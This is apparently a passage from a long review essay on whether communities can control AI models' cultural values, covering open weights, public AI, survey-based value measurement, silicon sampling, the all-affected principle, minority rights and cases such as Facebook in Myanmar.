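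Some projects have involved outsiders much earlier. BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated, brought together more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations to build the model BLOOM, with subsidised time on a French public supercomputer. A newer project, Marin, does its research in public from the first day, so anyone can follow an experiment or propose a change to the code. These projects show that a large group can take part before the training text is fixed.

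But taking part in them requires considerable expertise and free time. BigScience's contributors wanted to learn skills, publish research and help the field, and they came from many more places than the staff of a typical AI company. A nurse in the clinic's region might have had useful opinions about medical text, but she would have needed to know that the project existed and to have months to spare. Linåker and colleagues interviewed only developers, so their study doesn't show whether the people these models later affected felt represented.

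In most cases, open weights transfer power from the developer to whoever runs a copy of the model. Closed models offer no comparable transfer, but people like Ticino's migrants gain power from open weights only if the operator is accountable to them.

### Whether home-built models fit better

Local control does not reliably produce models that suit local people. In 2025 researchers at Seoul National University tested sovereign models in six languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than the Korean models in Korean and the Thai models in Thai, though Alibaba's Qwen2 came first in Chinese. A model that a country's institutions build for their own people can still do worse on this test than one from a foreign company with more money and data.

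Judging by the Chinese result, resources are a likely explanation. Alibaba had engineers, computers and a lot of Chinese text, whereas Thai developers had far fewer engineers and computers and much less Thai text. Being local may help a developer who already has enough of these resources, but may not make up for a shortage.

However, the test is a weak guide to cultural alignment because it relied on exam questions. GPT-4o could have done better on knowledge while the local models gave more polite replies, or the other way round.

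The models are also old. GPT-4o and Qwen2 both came out in 2024, and open models have improved a great deal since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A developer in Seoul or Bangkok who adapts one of these open models starts with a far stronger model than the developers whose work was tested in 2025. The adapted models might now beat closed ones in Korean and Thai, but general capability scores cannot show whether they do.

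Local control would still have some value if the local model scored lower. If a Thai ministry finds that its own model uses the wrong forms of address for monks, it can order a correction, but it can only ask OpenAI to correct one of its models. Patients might reasonably accept a slightly less knowledgeable chatbot if they could get its mistakes fixed, but not if it lacked knowledge about the dose of a medicine.

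### Public AI

In 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, published the results of a workshop whose participants disagreed about whether openness is sufficient. Public AI is one proposal for providing what openness lacks. Its supporters want public institutions to provide models, data and computing as a service that anyone can use, as they provide libraries and roads. The plan usually includes open release, but a public body, rather than a company with its own commercial plans, would pay for the next version and be accountable for it.

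A public developer would help with several of the problems described above. It has no product to protect, so it has less reason to hide its training data. It could host models for people who have no suitable computer, and it could keep serving languages that are unprofitable to support. Developers who now rely on Alibaba's releases would have another supplier. Apertus is the closest example so far.

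Most governments could afford to develop a small model. IBM told the index's researchers that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million: $4 million to prepare the data, $2 million for experiments to find good settings, $2 million for the final run of the first training stage, and $2 million for later training and the tests that went with it. By that estimate, the biggest expense is choosing and cleaning the text, which is also where a community's knowledge would be most useful. A public developer could pay speakers of a minority language to do some of this work and give them a vote on which text to include.

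Public ownership does not guarantee a community power over a model. The developers of Apertus wrote its charter before they surveyed residents, and a public developer can neglect a minority just as a company can. Public AI is therefore a remedy only if its funding comes with rules about who makes decisions. For example, a parliament could require the developer to get consent from a language's speakers before training on their recordings, and to keep old versions available for clinics that do not want to upgrade.

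### Evidence that would show openness to be enough

None of the studies of Hugging Face can settle whether access to a model gives a community power over it, because they count models and downloads and contain no information about the patients, claimants or pupils on whom people use the models. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose very little about this, and that none gives detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

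Researchers could get better evidence from a trial in 60 clinics where patients had complained about a chatbot's manner. Twenty clinics would keep a closed model. Another 20 would get an open one, with money and an engineer to adapt it, and their managers would make all the decisions. The last 20 would get the same model, money and engineer, but a patients' council could block any major change. After two years, interviewers from outside the clinics would ask patients and relatives how well the chatbot suited them and record how many complaints had led to a change.

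If the second and third groups did equally well, and both did better than the first, supporters of openness would have a strong case that weights and resources are enough. But equal averages would not be sufficient, because the daughter who wants contraception and a patient from a minority family in the region would also have to do as well in the second group as in the third. If the third group did better, the council would have added something that access had not provided. If all three did equally well, the complaints might have had little to do with who controlled the model.

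Some evidence that is easier to gather would also help. Researchers could find communities that have publicly objected to a model's behaviour and trace whether anyone made a better version, how long it took, and whether the organisation they complained about ever installed it. Perplexity fixed R1's evasions within weeks, but it was a company with its own engineers and a commercial reason to act. A few cases in which a small community without those advantages got the same result, from a system that someone else was running, would support the argument more than another million downloads would.

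## Can a community's values be measured from outside?

A patients' council costs money and takes time, and a good enough measurement might make it unnecessary. If a questionnaire captured the values of the clinic's region, the foreign developer could train its model to match the results without giving anyone in the region a continuing role. A model that could imitate the region's people would be cheaper still, because the developer would not have to interview them. Researchers have tested both ideas many times, mostly on whole countries.

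### Placing a model on a map of values

Much of this work starts from the World Values Survey. Its seventh round collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, participation and personal freedom. The two axes account for about 71% of the variance between societies. Countries' positions change little from one round to the next, with correlations above 0.9 according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

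The map needs only ten indicators, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026): happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, which national goals should come first, and which qualities children should learn.

Researchers place countries on a map by averaging each country's answers to each question, putting the averages on a common scale, and finding the two weighted combinations along which countries differ most. They then ask a language model the same questions, telling it to answer as an average human being and accepting only a number or a listed option. They apply the same calculation to its answers to place it on the map, and treat the nearest countries as the ones whose values the model shares.

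*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) did this with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The study became a standard reference for the claim that chatbots have Western values. But it measured how models answer when asked for an opinion, whereas patients at the clinic mostly ask for advice.

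### How much of an answer is noise

A person who says today that God is very important to her will probably say so next week. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked whether the same is true of models. They repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They put each question to a model 10 times in identical words, then in 30 different wordings that combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). For each model and question they calculated:

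*noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture*

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from their average. The first covers the identical repetitions, and the second covers the different wordings. The third measures how much the average answers vary across all the models, and Nguyen and Ahmad treat this variation as the cultural signal.

Suppose a model rates the importance of God from 1 to 10. When researchers repeat the question word for word, half its answers are 4 and half are 5, so σ_seed is 0.5. Across the different wordings, half are 3 and half are 5, so σ_prompt is 1. The four models in the study have average answers of 4, 4, 6 and 6, so σ_culture is also 1. The ratio is (0.5 + 1) / 1 = 1.5, so the noise is larger than the differences between the models.

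In the real study, the ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases with enough answers to calculate it, and reached 5.56. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B, a small model, by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between real countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Two models have no position on the map because Llama 3.1 refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Safety training tends to make models avoid the questions that best distinguish countries.

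The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends partly on the other models' answers. If the two higher averages in the example had been 10 instead of 6, σ_culture would have been 3 and the ratio 0.5, even though the first model's answers had not changed. A high ratio therefore means that the questions do not reliably distinguish one model from another, though they might still distinguish all of the models from Jordan.

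The Western lean remained. All ten models that the researchers could place, including the Chinese ones, landed in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported. But the positions of individual models were noisy. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini ended up about three units apart, though the same company built both. Most of the 12 models were small and came out in 2024, so the noise may be lower in current ones.

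### The form of the question

Opinion pollsters have long known that the layout of a questionnaire affects people's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this effect on five leading models of the time, using 180 opinion questions. They changed only whether the options ran from most to least or from least to most, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

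In another experiment, the same researchers asked models to compare cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. Requiring a model to explain its reasoning before rating them changed which values it appeared to favour.

Khan and colleagues also examined a report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between lives in one country and lives in another. Khan's team found a similar hierarchy among 11 countries when they forced a choice, but when they added the option "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. That result weakens the original claim but doesn't fully refute it, since a model that avoids a comparison when it can may still favor one side when it has to choose. The clinic's chatbot often has to choose, because it must either suggest bringing a relative or omit the suggestion.

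Khan and colleagues tested whether a developer could measure a few values and infer the rest. They used Geert Hofstede's six dimensions for scoring countries, which cover traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They sorted 65 countries into groups by all six scores, then tried to recover the groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the results were close to random. This was true of real survey data as well as models' answers, so the problem lies partly in culture itself. A developer who knows that the clinic's families respect hierarchy could not infer from that how they feel about saving for the future.

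### The narrow range of model answers

The Western lean might be an artefact of asking ten opinion questions in English, as Nguyen and Ahmad suspect. Better evidence comes from a large Meta project on how models answer ordinary requests. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. For most prompts, they prepared one answer at each end of one of the map's axes and a balanced one in between. If a user mentions a loss, for instance, one reply might offer the comfort of faith, and another might say that healing takes time.

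The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to match the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and picked a favourite from four answers, one of which was a standard reply from Meta's Llama. People's preferences varied widely in every country. The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English and used GPT-4o to judge which values the replies expressed. Nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner of the map, a range that covered only 41% of the people.

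That percentage is rough because each person's score rests on about seven choices per axis, and someone choosing at random could easily seem fairly traditional or fairly secular. The models' lean is more certain, because it appeared in all 21 of them and without anyone asking for an opinion. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

Other researchers have found that a model's country of origin matters. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website. Each pair broadly followed its own country's pattern on Hofstede's dimensions. But for this comparison the researchers kept only the statements on which the pairs disagreed, which would exaggerate any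 national difference. The findings are compatible in any case, because Chinese models can be less individualist than American ones and still more individualist than most of the world's people.

A model's narrow range of answers also undermines the data that developers collect to widen it, as Bhatia and colleagues found with standard sets of paired answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a prompt from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one that stressed survival. Even PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries compared answers from 21 models, had this problem. Zhang's team used PRISM's answers to train models towards each end of the two axes, and the trained models were barely distinguishable from the originals.

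As a remedy, the team asked one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. Answers expressing traditional values then appeared in 60% of the sets, and answers expressing survival values in 53%. Models fine-tuned on such sets expressed the intended values more strongly than the original models about 70% to 90% of the time. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these values from varied answers, but not that people would like the outcome.

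The team used the technique to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. People from the same five countries compared four answers at a time in conversations of two to four turns.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical person's conversations | 6 | 26 |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
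| Written reasons | Usually one per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

Having ten people judge the same prompt, rather than one, lets researchers see where a population disagrees. The sample is less representative than YouGov's, since Meta hired the participants through a data-labelling platform, but 2,215 of them form a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. No participant represents a community as small as the clinic's. The method is still useful there, because families who compared four deliberately different answers would at least see one that mentioned an elder.

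### Telling a model whose values to use

Developers could also leave the model unchanged and tell it which country to answer for. When Tao and colleagues did this, the later GPT models gave answers closer to the surveyed values for 71% to 81% of countries. Khan and colleagues got less encouraging results when they told five models to answer as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. After software optimised the instructions, the ratio was still 1.94. Some of this distance may come from comparing a model's single choice with a national average, which rarely falls at the end of a scale.

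The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 survey questions to four newer models in seven languages. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between each answer and the distribution of real answers in the matching country. For GPT-5.4, the starting distance was about 0.34. Telling the model "I am from" a country reduced the distance by 0.007, asking it to answer as if it came from there by 0.031, and asking how someone from there would answer by 0.073. The last method also worked best for two of the other three models.

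GPT-5.4 could therefore predict a country's opinions considerably better than it adapted to a user from that country. Patients at the clinic are in the same position as that user. The model should not necessarily adapt, though, because a young woman who mentions her country has not asked for the majority view of contraception there.

The gains were largest for religion and much smaller for trust in institutions and for democracy, where models sometimes moved away from respondents' answers. Models built for a particular language did no better. Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from Arab respondents' answers when Wedgwood's team asked it to predict them, while all four general models moved closer. Jais is much smaller than those four, though, so this is weak evidence against local models in general.

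Even a very consistent model can be wrong. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, studied JEV, a model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. They had it answer Hofstede's questions as 12 Saudi characters and 12 American characters who were otherwise identical, and its answers barely changed across repetitions. The Saudi and American answers mostly differed in the same direction as Hofstede's own scores for the two countries, but JEV reversed one of the six dimensions, rating Saudis 33 points lower than Americans on long-term orientation, where Hofstede rates them 10 points higher. The overall gap between the Saudi and American answers was also smaller in Arabic than in English.

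Asseri and Asseri warn of a problem that affects many earlier studies. Each of Hofstede's scores includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. Researchers can therefore compare the gap between two of a model's characters with the gap between two countries, but they cannot say how far the model's scores are from Saudi Arabia's.

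### Simulated respondents

Some researchers go further and replace the people in a survey with a model, a practice called silicon sampling. It began when Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of American voters and reproduced the pattern of opinion in a national election study. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes a later project whose simulated people matched real people's answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers when asked again. But the researchers had first interviewed each person for two hours, and a clinic that had done the same would have little need for a simulation.

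Cheaper simulations get averages roughly right but leave out much of the disagreement. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated Singaporeans' answers varied less than real people's on every question, with only about 24% of the variance overall. The main exception to this large loss was homosexuality, where the models kept about two-thirds or more of the variance, perhaps because they had learned that Singaporeans argue about it. Simulations would be more likely to miss a disagreement that has received little coverage, such as who should hear a diagnosis first in a rural district.

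*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) offers an explanation. A real person's answer depends partly on what happens to come to mind, so two farmers of the same age and religion will often disagree. A model given only a description of a person tends to give the answer that the description suggests. Simulated people also fail to combine opinions as real people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that neither detailed descriptions nor fine-tuning has reproduced the links between answers in the World Values Survey, and that an ordinary statistical method without a language model does as well as the best simulations.

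The errors run in different directions. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared people in ten countries with ten models, each of which answered on a country's behalf in six different ways. It used a technique from anthropology that estimates a group's shared answers and how strongly its members agree on them. On religion, the models matched people's shared answers but agreed on them more strongly than people did. On science and technology, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but they matched fewer than half of people's shared answers. On happiness, people in the five countries with less ethnic diversity agreed with one another, but the models did not reproduce that agreement. A developer with only the simulation could not tell which of these errors it contained.

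### What people do in concrete situations

Surveying real people avoids these problems, but a questionnaire may still contain the wrong kind of question. Yao, Hwang and colleagues tested this most directly in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, where they released the Re3Culture dataset in October 2026. They recruited more than 700 people across ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups, with at least 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They also checked that participants had long experience of the relevant culture.

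Participants first completed two standard questionnaires. One measures the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction, and the other covers Hofstede's dimensions. They then chose topics, wrote rules for how people should behave, and picked situations they considered realistic, important and distinctive of their culture. For each situation, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote the answer they thought right, and described answers to avoid. In all, they covered more than 6,000 situated questions.

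Questionnaires that capture what developers need should predict these rankings. Yao and colleagues took pairs of values that a person had ranked one above the other in a situation, and checked whether that person's questionnaire put them in the same order. It did 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model translated people's own words into Schwartz's ten values and must have made some mistakes.

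But the rankings also changed with the subject, which no fixed profile could reproduce. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice, but on personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity. The daughter at the clinic could truthfully tell a surveyor that she values obedience and still put her own judgment first about contraception.

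Nationality was also a limited guide to people's values. Groups within a culture, such as old and young, differed by an average of 0.306 on the questionnaire's scale, close to the 0.354 between cultures. Small groups produce noisier averages, but random samples of participants resembled their whole community more closely than these groups did, so chance cannot explain all of the difference within cultures. These figures do not measure how much such divisions matter politically.

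Yao and colleagues also had models simulate members of the four communities. The simulated members were too alike, and they resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. In Singapore, they matched the three largest ethnic groups better than smaller ones such as Eurasians. An outsider who relied on these simulations would learn least about the people whose views are already hardest to find out.

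Ratings of chatbot answers, which are usually used for training, also revealed little about values. The team returned to PRISM and examined the reasons its users gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. One cause may be that PRISM's answers had similar values to begin with, a problem Zhang and colleagues identified. Yet even for the pairs of answers that differed most in values, only 10.4% of explanations mentioned them. Helpfulness and accuracy may also explain much of the 80% agreement in OpenAI's ranking study.

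The team also found people who gave the same answer for different reasons, as mothers at the clinic might. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, one out of concern for accuracy and the other out of concern for public order.

### What the clinic could learn from a survey

Surveys can still reveal large differences despite these problems. Suppose the clinic asked 300 families and found that four in five wanted a relative present for bad news, while the chatbot suggested this in only two of 100 test conversations. Noise could not plausibly explain so large a gap, and the clinic would know that something needed fixing. The Western lean is a finding of this kind because it has appeared in both opinion questions and ordinary requests, and across developers, even though the precise position of any one model means very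 little.

Repeating the survey would also show whether families' values had changed, which models do poorly at detecting. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to describe the values of 40 countries in different years. The models placed most countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but the placements tended to be several years out of date. The models also understated how far countries had moved and rarely reproduced reversals. Small changes are hard to detect even with real respondents. For 19 of the 40 countries, the survey data could not show whether values had moved steadily or reversed direction. Changes would be harder still to detect in the clinic's samples, which would be much smaller than a national survey's.

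Even with the figures, somebody would still have to choose which values the clinic's chatbot should follow, and further measurement could not settle that choice. Yao and colleagues asked the same people for their own values and for the values they believed their community held, and the two sets of answers differed. A chatbot could reflect what patients privately want or what they think everyone else expects, which may be out of date or a stereotype. Simulated respondents came closer to the values people believed their community held.

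Someone also has to choose the questions. Given the same list of topics, Singaporeans picked religion and politics more often than the other participants, and Chinese participants picked family more often. Yao's team could discover this because it let members of each community select the situations, although GPT-5.2 had already screened the list. An outsider writing a questionnaire for the clinic would probably ask about elders and diagnoses, since families have complained about those, but might not think to ask about the phone that a daughter shares with her mother.

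## Who speaks for a community, and who is left out?

A clinic that adapts its own copy of a model can act without asking anyone. The other four positions require someone to speak for the families: a survey participant, a council member, the guardian of an archive or a member of parliament. Any of these people may misjudge what the families want, or have a reason to misreport it.

### The all-affected principle

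Before a group can vote, someone has to decide who belongs to it. The group can't settle this by voting, because it would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Most democracies decide membership by citizenship and territory. The all-affected principle holds instead that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to help make it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Many supporters now apply it to companies as well as governments, so it appeals to people who live far from the developers of the AI systems they encounter.

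Dahl noticed that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision had odd implications. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

The philosopher Robert Goodin worked out where this idea leads in a 2007 paper, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. Suppose the clinic can afford either to teach its chatbot a second minority language or to improve its advice on diabetes. The first option would affect speakers of that language, and the second would affect diabetics. Nobody can know who will actually be affected until the clinic has chosen, so that can't determine who takes part in the choice. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any of the options might affect. But the clinic could also have spent the money on a nurse, or on a well in another country, and anybody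 might gain from a different list of options. He concludes that, ideally, nearly every person alive would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz, 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*).

Goodin knew this was impractical and suggested approximating it through international law, which could make decision-makers compensate outsiders. Lagerspetz replies that an ideal without boundaries doesn't help us draw the boundaries that any real institution needs.

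Goodin also thought that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. But random votes rarely cancel exactly. Suppose 1,000 patients all want the same rule and a million strangers vote at random. The strangers' margin for one side or the other would typically be about 1,000 votes (the square root of a million), and they would defeat the patients roughly one time in six. If a mild prejudice divided the strangers 51 to 49, their margin of 20,000 would decide the vote. Lagerspetz points out that real people do vote on prejudices and on preferences about how others should live. A small community therefore needs the right to exclude outsiders from some decisions as well as the right to take part in others.

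Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, avoids Goodin's conclusion by counting only effects on people's essential interests, meaning their ability to develop their capacities and to govern their own lives. The more a decision affects these interests, the stronger people's claim to influence it. They can have that influence through protest, legal standing or a group that argues for them, as well as through a vote.

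This version also answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that a woman's choice of husband affects the suitors she rejects, yet they get no vote on it. Warren replies that the purpose of having a say is to let people govern their own lives, so it cannot entitle others to make an essential choice for them. By the same reasoning, a mother at the clinic may care deeply about whether her daughter uses contraception, but that does not give her the right to decide.

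Perhaps people with more at stake in a decision should have more voting power over it. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. They also consider giving everyone the same total voting power to distribute across decisions as they like. A young woman could then use most of hers on the chatbot's confidentiality rules. However, weighting votes requires someone to judge the stakes, and letting people distribute their votes favours any bloc organised enough to agree where to use them.

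In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, David Miller (2020) doubts that having something at stake in a decision earns a person a vote. Job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but they don't sit on the selection committee. Miller argues that people can usually demand only that decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also get a hearing, and in fewer cases a place on the deciding body. To settle who gets a place, he prefers the all-subjected principle, which includes people whom an authority binds or coerces in ways that shape their lives. Amsterdam's welfare applicants would qualify, because the city has power over them. Speakers of a language that a foreign company drops from its chatbot probably would not. Warren objects to the principle because it leaves out this kind of harm.

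Miller adds that a seat on the deciding body may not bring influence. If the clinic gave young women two of its council's twelve seats, the other ten members could always outvote them and might harden their position in response. He suggests settling together who decides, for whom, and on which issues. The clinic could let the whole council decide how formally the chatbot speaks, but require the young women's consent for any change to what it keeps confidential.

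The least ambitious use of the all-affected principle may be the most practical for AI. Fung and Gray describe it as a tripwire, which gives reason to investigate when a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. A developer can act on such a warning without first listing everyone who might have a claim.

### Minorities within minorities

A council elected by every adult in the region can still treat some of them badly. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, saw "a real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) attributes this tension partly to leaders, who may exaggerate their group's unity to strengthen their case to outsiders. Leaders can easily mislead a foreign developer in this way if it has met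 no one else in the group.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends minority rights, arguing that people need a secure culture to have meaningful choices. He accepts external protections, which a group claims against outsiders, but rejects internal restrictions, which it imposes on its own members. A licence that stops a foreign company from selling elders' recordings is an external protection. If a clinic's council asks its chatbot to withhold information about contraception from girls, that is an internal restriction.

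The rule restricts the girls, since it limits what they may learn and the foreign company loses nothing by it, though the council might call it a protection because the foreign model gives the girls these ideas. Other cases are harder to classify. Feminist critics of Kymlicka point to a Pueblo membership rule that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group. Protecting the tribe's self-government from outsiders means letting its leaders keep the rule. Similarly, a power to veto foreign updates protects the clinic's region, but the council could use it to block an update that answers girls' questions better.

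Some liberals would not interfere with a group as long as its members can leave, but they disagree about what that requires, as Kymlicka explains in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*. Chandran Kukathas thinks a legal right to leave is enough. Joseph Raz also requires that people know what the wider society offers and have the skills to succeed in it. Okin thinks women need still more, including state action against customs and stereotypes that make leaving impossible. On Raz's view, withholding information is especially wrong because a girl cannot choose an option she has never heard of. A chatbot does much less damage if it gives her the facts but phrases them in a way her mother would approve of.

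In *Culture Constrains*, Halley criticises the habit of treating women's issues as the only problem with cultural rights. A gay man or a religious dissenter in the region could have as much to fear from the council as the daughter does.

Overruling the council from outside can also backfire. After French schools banned headscarves, some Muslim parents moved their daughters to religious schools, where the girls met fewer competing views. Parents at the clinic might likewise take away their daughters' phones. Sassen (1999), in *Culture Beyond Gender*, suggests that reducing discrimination against a whole minority may help women within it fight the norms that oppress them. A developer that first fixed the chatbot's poor grasp of the region's language might find it easier to raise the subject of contraception.

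Some feminist philosophers favour deliberation and would give special weight to the views of the women at the centre of a dispute. At the clinic, this would mean asking girls privately, before the council votes, what they want to know. Their answers might differ from what the council and the developer expect.

### Where human rights limit deference

Liberals disagree about what limits to place on minority cultures. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, writes that some ask only for basic civility, such as not committing murder or inciting hatred, while others add a right to leave. Kymlicka goes further and asks communities to respect basic liberties and the equality of the sexes. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) argues that every government, including a minority's own, should be held to human rights standards. He warns that people who reject human rights in the name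 of tradition may be protecting their own authority to define it.

Under such a limit, the council could have the chatbot suggest bringing a relative, but not hide health information from girls. But the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises that parents may guide their children in ways that suit each child's developing abilities, so a chatbot could reasonably say less to a girl of 10 than to one of 17. A rule that withheld this information from both, and applied only to girls, would be very hard to defend.

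Several people dispute the limit. Kukathas would tolerate even communities that "bring up children unschooled and illiterate". James Tully and others argue that conquered Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the state existed, so the state never gained the right to impose liberal norms on them. Critics such as Shelley Wright see human rights as the product of a white, male, European culture.

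Kymlicka partly agrees with these critics, because individual rights alone can leave a minority defenceless. Freedom of movement, for example, lets a majority settle in a minority's homeland until it outnumbers the people who were there first. Something similar happened on Greenlandic Wikipedia, where everyone had an equal right to edit and outsiders wrote nearly all the text. Kymlicka therefore wants minorities and their individual members to have rights at the same time.

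Kymlicka also distinguishes the principle of individual rights from the institutions that enforce it. Many American Indian leaders endorse the individual rights in the US constitution but do not want the Supreme Court to review tribal decisions, because that court approved the seizure of their land. Kymlicka quotes Joseph Carens, who wrote that people may experience "a lot of the institution and very little of the principle". Many of these leaders would accept international monitoring if it also checked whether the United States kept its treaties.

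An AI company is even less suited to judge than a federal court. If it overruled the clinic's council to protect girls while training on the elders' recordings without consent, families would have good reason to doubt its motives. An outside body that heard girls' complaints about the council and the council's complaints about the company would be more credible.

No such body exists yet, and the chatbot has to respond to girls in the meantime. If a girl asks about contraception, it could say that it does not discuss the subject and tell her where she can ask in confidence. The council would keep some control over its chatbot, and she would know that help exists. If the nearest place to ask is a day's journey away, this compromise fails and the chatbot should answer her.

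### The Rohingya, on Facebook and in the camps

More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh after the army attacked them in August 2017. Facebook had been slow to act on the hateful posts that preceded the attacks, partly because few of its staff could read them. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had only two people reviewing Burmese posts in early 2015. Reuters, working with a human rights centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims still on the site. Facebook's translation software had turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar.

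With open weights, a local group might have built a better Burmese hate speech detector but could not have made Facebook use it. Consultation was not enough either, because researchers and campaigners had warned the company for years. The power to stop such posts from spreading might have saved lives if the right people had held it. A council elected by Facebook's users in Myanmar would have had a Buddhist majority, and the government denied most Rohingya citizenship, so the power would have had to rest with the Rohingya themselves or with an outside human rights body.

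In the camps, refugees needed an identity card to receive aid. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, registered them jointly with Bangladesh. Bangladesh then sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with photographs and thumbprints, so that Myanmar could assess who might return. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees by telephone, and all but one said that nobody had mentioned sharing their data with Myanmar when they registered. UNHCR disputed this and said its staff had asked for consent.

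Publishing a model's weights would not have helped here, because the harm came from a database. With better consultation, people would at least have known what they were agreeing to, though someone who needs a card to get food is not free to refuse. A refugee committee that could block the transfer without putting anyone's rations at risk would have protected people better than 830,000 separate consent forms.

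### Disabled people and speakers of small languages

Some harms are too subtle for a developer to notice. In a study published in 2023, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability and marked up its answers. Participants rarely found the answers openly offensive, but they objected to stereotypes that a filter for insults would miss, such as disabled people existing to inspire others and able-bodied people coming to the rescue.

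Consultation helped to find the problem. Participants also recommended training on material that presents disability positively, but they could not make a developer follow this advice. Open weights would let a disability organisation repeat the consultation on each new model without an invitation, and retrain a copy if it could pay for the work. People who encounter the model through an employer's recruitment software would still need the employer to install the improved version.

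Only a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 spoken languages have much presence in training data, according to *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026). Safety training also depends on data, and researchers have found that it works less reliably in languages that have little. A chatbot that recognises a suicidal message in English may miss one in a smaller language.

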